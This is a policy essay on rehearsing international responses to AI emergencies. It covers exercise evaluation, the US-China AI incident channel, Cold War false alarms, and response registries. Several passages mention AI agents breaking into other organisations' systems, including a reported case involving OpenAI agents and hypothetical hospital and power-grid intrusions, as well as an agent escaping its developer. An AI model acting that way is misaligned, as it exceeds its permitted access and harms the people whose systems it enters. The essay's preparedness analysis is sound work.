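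A minister told the House of Lords that the full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and it does not appear to have come out by early December. The inquiry had recommended publishing a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. More than a year has passed since the third day of Pegasus, although the government can argue that the exercise did not end until the recovery phase. The most useful part of the report will be a list of actions with owners and deadlines, which people can compare with what officials have done by 2028 or 2029.

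### What would settle the question for AI?

Researchers could start by testing whether AI exercises find the faults that occur in real incidents. After each exercise, the evaluators would list what they expect to go wrong in a real incident and deposit the list with an independent body. When an incident occurs, reviewers who had no part in the exercise would compare the list with what happened. They should count the faults that the evaluators missed as well as those they predicted. The predictions must be specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "the data-centre country will wait for a court order", rather than "communication will be difficult", which will always come true.

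An independent evaluator could check whether governments fix the problems that exercises reveal by counting how many corrective actions pass a new test within a year. Britain set a low standard after Exercise Cygnus, completing only 8 of the exercise's 22 lessons in more than three and a half years.

The effect of exercises on performance is hard to measure because countries that hold many exercises probably also have more staff and money, so they might respond better anyway. One solution is to choose at random which countries go first. Suppose 20 countries sign a protocol and the organisers can run exercises for only ten of them in the first year. They draw lots, and the other ten wait until the second year. Six months after the first exercises, someone sends an unannounced test notice to all 20 contact points and compares how the two groups respond.

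Suppose nine of the ten countries that exercised pass the notice on in time, but only four of the others do. If the exercise made no difference and the same 13 countries would have succeeded anyway, choosing the exercise group by lot would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The organisers would need more countries or several rounds to be confident that the exercise helped. Testing the first group again in the second year would show how quickly the benefit fades.

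Whole countries, rather than individual officers, should be chosen by lot to practise, because in Manchester people who had practised helped those who had not. Countries will also help each other to some extent. If officials in a country that has practised keep telephoning a neighbour that has not until somebody answers, the neighbour will do better than it would have done alone, and the exercise will look less effective than it was.

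The same method could compare types of exercise. Half of the countries could discuss the emergency in a tabletop, and the other half could use their real channels. If both groups did equally well six months later, organisers could save money by holding more tabletops.

Even an unannounced test isn't a real emergency, so to gather evidence on real outcomes, governments and developers could record the same details for every AI incident, including minor ones: when someone first noticed it, when the first notice reached another country, when the developer supplied its records and when responders contained the system. Minor incidents are common enough for reviewers to compare cases of similar severity from before and after a country's first exercise. The records would be most useful if governments agreed to keep them before anyone knew whether the results would be favorable.

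If countries that took part in an exercise respond no faster than the others six months later, a large exercise every two years is probably the wrong format, and the money would be better spent on short monthly drills. If they are faster at sending notices but no faster at stopping the system, the money should go towards legal powers and technical tools.

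## Can rival states and private developers take part in the same exercise?

A randomised trial with 20 countries would reveal little about the most serious AI emergencies if the United States and China stayed out, because most of the leading developers are based in those two countries. Each sees the other as its main rival in AI. They have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but as of early December 2026 there is no public sign that they have rehearsed using it.

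### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). That month, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

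The governments agreed to set up the channel a few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

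In November Bessent said that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, so it was apparently not yet finished, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu asking whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The channel has no published contact points, escalation threshold or deadlines.

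Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. There seem to be no public reports that the AI dialogue planned for November took place, or that either government has sent a message through the channel.

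Placing the AI dialogue inside the trade talks probably made it easier to start, since the officials already knew each other, but it could also make the channel fragile. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and a duty officer should be able to rely on the emergency line during a tariff dispute. The Shenzhen meeting did go ahead three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, which is mildly encouraging.

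### What an exercise gives away

A government that takes part in a realistic exercise shows the other participants how it would behave in a real emergency. If its contact point takes five hours to answer on a Sunday, a rival learns when to attack. If its delegation identifies the attackers sooner than the evidence allows, the rival may guess that the government is intercepting someone's messages.

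Organisers can remove much of this risk by inventing the intelligence. Each delegation receives a written report that names a suspect and gives a level of confidence, so nobody has to use or reveal a real source. Organisers can also invent the models, server logs and power grids. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. That is a serious obstacle to a treaty with inspections, but an exercise about an invented model does not require access to real weights.

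Response times are harder to hide, because measuring them is often the purpose of the exercise. Each government could keep its detailed results private and tell the others only whether it met the deadline. Rivals would learn less from one another, but a government that found its phone went unanswered on Sundays could still fix the problem.

States can also share some useful information with little risk. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) points out that research on making models safer is partly separate from research on making them more capable. AI companies already publish some of their safety tests for this reason. Governments could similarly exchange methods for confirming that an agent has stopped, which wouldn't reveal how to build a better agent. The distinction is less clear for cyberattacks, because a detailed account of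 how to stop an agent may also show how to evade that defence.

### Developers with something to lose

A developer that joins an exercise may have to say when it would suspend a profitable model. Competitors could use the answer to win its customers, and a regulator could turn it into a rule. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies therefore prefer to keep their triggers vague, which lets managers decide later and preserves their bargaining power.

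Governments cannot easily do without AI companies' expertise. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major AI companies spend in a week.

Shoker and colleagues list methods that other industries use to share sensitive information, such as removing names, appointing a trusted third party, signing confidentiality agreements and auditing security. In an exercise with rival states, each developer could also deal only with its own government. An American company would send its records to American officials, who would decide what to pass to their Chinese counterparts, and a Chinese company would do the same through its own officials. This is slower than putting everyone in one room, but information would probably travel this way in a real emergency, so the delay is worth measuring.

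These methods protect a company that is willing to take part, but don't give an unwilling one a reason to join. Wilkinson and colleagues would like AI companies to agree on their roles in a crisis, but admit that current competition makes such agreements very difficult. Organisers should not wait for every developer to volunteer. They can have someone play a missing company, but that person should sometimes refuse requests, because a real developer is likely to be far less cooperative than one that always agrees.

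### Countries without developers

A country with no major AI developer may be invited to an exercise but given no decisions to make. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2008 financial crisis as a warning, because rich countries wrote most of the new banking rules and poorer countries had to accept them. If only countries with developers shape the exercises, the resulting protocol is likely to serve those countries' needs first.

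The hospital attack shows why this would be a mistake even for the powerful countries. The government of the country where the hospitals are sees the harm first, holds much of the evidence and decides whether to accuse anyone in public. It can hardly practise that decision by watching others play. In RAND's exercises, Americans playing their own leaders wanted to attribute attacks jointly with allies, but no ally was there to agree or object.

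While writing the scenario, organisers could ask, for each delegation, what would change if it made the opposite decision. If nothing would change, the delegation is only observing, and organisers could give it evidence that nobody else has or let it write some of the injects (events introduced during the exercise). The Dalian exercise recorded every participant's judgement separately, which at least prevented the largest delegations from answering for everyone.

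Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that "middle powers" such as Singapore, Switzerland and India could provide neutral venues and use their control over parts of the supply chain. They propose regional crisis hubs and shared laboratories for examining evidence to help countries with few specialists. An exercise could test such a hub by having two of its members request the same experts at the same time.

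### When someone takes the exercise for the real thing

On 9 November 1979, American fighter aircraft took off in response to a false warning of a missile attack. Someone had mistakenly transmitted a recorded training scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the error in under six minutes. The aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level.

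The NORAD error happened inside one country's own systems, but a rival could also misread an exercise. In November 1983, Soviet forces took unusual steps to increase their readiness while NATO was holding Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. A later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise was hiding preparations for a real attack, but that the depth of this fear was unknown.

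Historians still disagree about the danger. Nate Jones has argued that Able Archer almost triggered a nuclear war, while Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the story of a war scare is largely a myth. American intelligence analysts judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent conflict. Governments can take the easiest precaution, telling rivals about an exercise beforehand, without settling this argument. Shoker and colleagues mention a stronger precaution from the Cold War, when states invited foreign observers to exercises that might otherwise have looked threatening.

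Both problems could arise in an AI exercise. A country outside the exercise might notice several governments isolating data centres and strengthening their military networks on the same morning, and conclude that they were about to launch a cyberattack. Inside the exercise, AI assistants could drop the label that marks a report as fictional. Eurasia Review describes how one assistant might summarise a fictional missile strike, a second turn the summary into a briefing and a third use the briefing to recommend a response. An officer would then see three documents that agreed because they were all based on the same fictional strike.

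Eurasia Review recommends keeping the exercise label on every summary and export, and giving training software only temporary access that cannot authorise real operations. It also suggests removing a label on purpose to see whether anyone notices. Duty officers in a joint AI exercise would need a phrase that means "this is real", because a real emergency could begin partway through and look like another scripted event.

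Unannounced tests are the best way to find out whether anyone answers, but they seem to conflict with advance notice. Participants could resolve most of the conflict by announcing that a test will take place sometime in March, keeping the day and hour secret, and starting every message with the word "exercise". The label would make the test slightly easier than a real emergency, since officers would know that nothing was at stake, but that seems acceptable when the participants are nuclear powers.

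### Who pays for preparation?

Even if participants overcame all these problems, they might still leave the work to one another. Mengesha argues that preparation for AI emergencies is a public good, which many benefit from whether or not they contribute. Whoever slows down a product, limits its use or keeps staff on standby bears the burden, while the benefits spread across society.

Suppose an emergency team costs one government $3 million a year and reduces expected losses by $1 million in each of five countries, including its own. Together the countries gain $5 million, but the government that pays is $2 million worse off, so it won't create the team alone. If all five split the cost, each pays $600,000 and comes out $400,000 ahead, though each would do better if the other four paid.

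The public good argument fits standby teams and spare computing capacity well, but it fits an emergency line between two governments less well. Such a line works only if both governments staff it, and those two governments get most of the benefit. If Washington and Beijing had no such line for years, mistrust probably explains this better than free-riding. The argument also cannot explain why companies and central banks have joined cyber exercises voluntarily. They presumably expect to gain enough themselves to make joining worthwhile.

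Mengesha also cites experiments with climate change games, in which players who wanted to cooperate still stopped investing in prevention when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay. AI developers are in a similar position because they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous. But players in a laboratory risk only small sums, so the experiments can at most suggest how developers would behave.

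The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and a public authority would run the registry. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts. Some details could stay restricted to those who need them.

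In the hospital attack, the registry could expose the conflict over when to close the attackers' account. If the developer planned to close it within an hour and the police wanted 24 hours of secret monitoring first, a clerk could spot this by comparing their plans, without an exercise. The organisers could then spend their time on problems that the written plans don't reveal.

Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail. Organisations might file impressive plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, or treat filing as a substitute for preparation. Companies might persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, or officials might use the registry to expand their own powers. Britain's false reassurance after Exercise Cygnus suggests that these dangers are real.

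To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests that organisations put up a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their own trigger occurs. Better plans could also earn easier access to government contracts or public computing power. However, the developer often holds the evidence of whether the trigger occurred, and the bond could encourage companies to file triggers that are unlikely ever to occur. Surprise exercises would be a better check, since evaluators would know exactly when the trigger occurred.

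Rival states would be reluctant to file plans, because attackers who knew the conditions under which a government will act would also know how far they could go without triggering a response. Mengesha considers global coordination unrealistic for now and would begin within countries, between friendly governments such as the United States and Britain, or among groups of companies. The registries should use compatible formats so they can be connected later. As of March 2026 this was only a proposal, and no trial had tested whether shared plans lead to faster responses.

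### Wait for a crisis, or build now?

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid, binding international agreement only after an AI crisis. In their view, the United States sees no reason to restrict its industry through treaties, China will not open its models to inspection, and other countries fear losing access to the technology. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse for these countries than cooperation, but only until attention moved elsewhere.

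Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft agreements now and keep them ready. They cite a US-led plan to gradually reduce the use of certain refrigerant gases, which was drafted years before countries adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. For AI, negotiators would settle the scope and main duties in advance, write separate modules for different kinds of crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement. They call this approach "explicitly second-best" and do not claim a crisis would be desirable.

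Their evidence supports the preparation better than the prediction. They chose three crises for variety and studied them in detail, so the cases cannot show how often a crisis produces an agreement. The 2008 financial crisis led to new international banking rules, partly because regulators already had institutions and shared technical knowledge. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 led to reforms in Britain but very little international governance. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and governments argued about its origins and competed for vaccines.

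Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that agreement is most likely when a crisis harms all the major powers equally and nobody can easily blame a rival. A faulty model that froze banks everywhere might meet these conditions. The hospital attack would not, because it harms one country using another country's model. An agent that escaped from an American or Chinese company would probably start an argument about blame. States may therefore struggle to cooperate in some of the emergencies where they most need to.

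Mengesha is similarly pessimistic about global agreement but draws the opposite conclusion. An imperfect arrangement that starts early gives institutions time to learn, while an AI emergency may be too severe and too fast for them to learn while responding. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also call for regular contact before an emergency.

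Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, made the most concrete regional proposal, an AI crisis liaison network, in a speech for AI Safety Asia at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The network would be a technical hotline built on two existing cybersecurity groups, FIRST, which connects incident response teams around the world, and APCERT, which does the same in the Asia-Pacific. Governments could widen these groups' mandates, add AI specialists to them or set up separate liaison points that connect to them.

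According to Tang, this "does not require political alignment. It requires technical trust." APCERT lends this some support, since its members include teams from both China and Taiwan, whose governments have no official relations. But technical groups cannot ignore politics altogether. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Even engineers who trust each other need permission to share a company's records, and they cannot order a developer to close an account. Tang's network would be most useful for sending the first warning and agreeing on what has happened, while governments decide what to do.

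The September agreement between Washington and Beijing shows that rivals can at least promise to create a communication channel before a catastrophe. This is consistent with the view of Wilkinson and colleagues, who allow for limited cooperation in narrow areas and recommend back-channels themselves. The agreement also followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so incidents short of a catastrophe may have provided some of the pressure for it. Both sides of the debate would build communication channels now, and they differ mainly over how much else is possible before a crisis. A government can test its channels now while drafting a treaty for later.

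### What rivals could rehearse first

Proposals to prepare for AI emergencies with an adversary predate the current talks. Shoker and colleagues reported on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab organised for AI companies, officials, academics and civil society. The participants discussed confidence-building measures, usually voluntary steps that make states more predictable to one another. Their list included crisis hotlines, incident sharing and tabletop exercises. Such measures can start small, involve only a few parties and change as the technology does, which makes them easier to accept than a treaty. However, the paper lists no authors from Chinese institutions, so the list shows what a mainly American group considered acceptable.

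Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that hotlines can fail. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. One researcher suggested that Chinese officers try above all to avoid blame for a mistake, while American officers put more weight on preventing escalation. If so, the two sides would have needed to agree beforehand that answering a call does not admit fault, and to practise answering when relations were good, since better equipment would not have helped.

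Partners with little trust could begin with activities that reveal very little.

| Activity | What they exchange | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Contact test | A labelled test message and a reply | Whether an officer answers and understands the message |
| Unclassified scenario | Decisions about invented countries and models | Whether both interpret a threshold in the same way |
| Unofficial meeting | Ideas from scientists and former officials | Which proposals their governments might accept |
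| Parallel exercises | Answers to a few agreed questions | Where their expectations of each other differ |

A contact test would especially suit the new US-China channel. It could show whether the difference between the terms "AI" and "SI" causes confusion and how long translation takes in the middle of the night. The results are also hard to fake, because the sender knows whether anyone replied.

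Unofficial meetings let participants explore an idea without committing their governments. Scientists from both countries already meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. Such a group could write an unclassified scenario that neither government would have to defend as its own. The group could not test an official procedure, because the people who would send a real notice would not be there.

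In parallel exercises, each government plays the same scenario separately, at home, with its own developers. In one possible scenario, AI agents from a fictional American company break into a Chinese power company. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that in a case like this it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate attack.

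Before the exercise starts, the two governments agree on three questions: when the American side would send a warning, when the Chinese side would expect one, and what evidence would persuade the Chinese side that the intrusion was an accident. Each government gives its answers to a neutral host, such as Singapore, which releases both sets at the same time so that neither government can adjust its answers to match the other's.

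The American team might answer that it would send a warning after 12 hours, once the company had confirmed that the agents were its own. The Chinese team might expect a call within two hours and treat silence after that as a sign of an attack. The governments would then have found a dangerous ten-hour gap without revealing any real capabilities. Either side could lie, but it would gain little by giving a deadline it didn't want the other to rely on.

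They could close the gap with a provisional notice that says only "an agent from one of our companies may be in your network; we are investigating". A month later, they could use a labelled test message to check whether the American duty officer can send it within two hours and whether anyone in Beijing replies.
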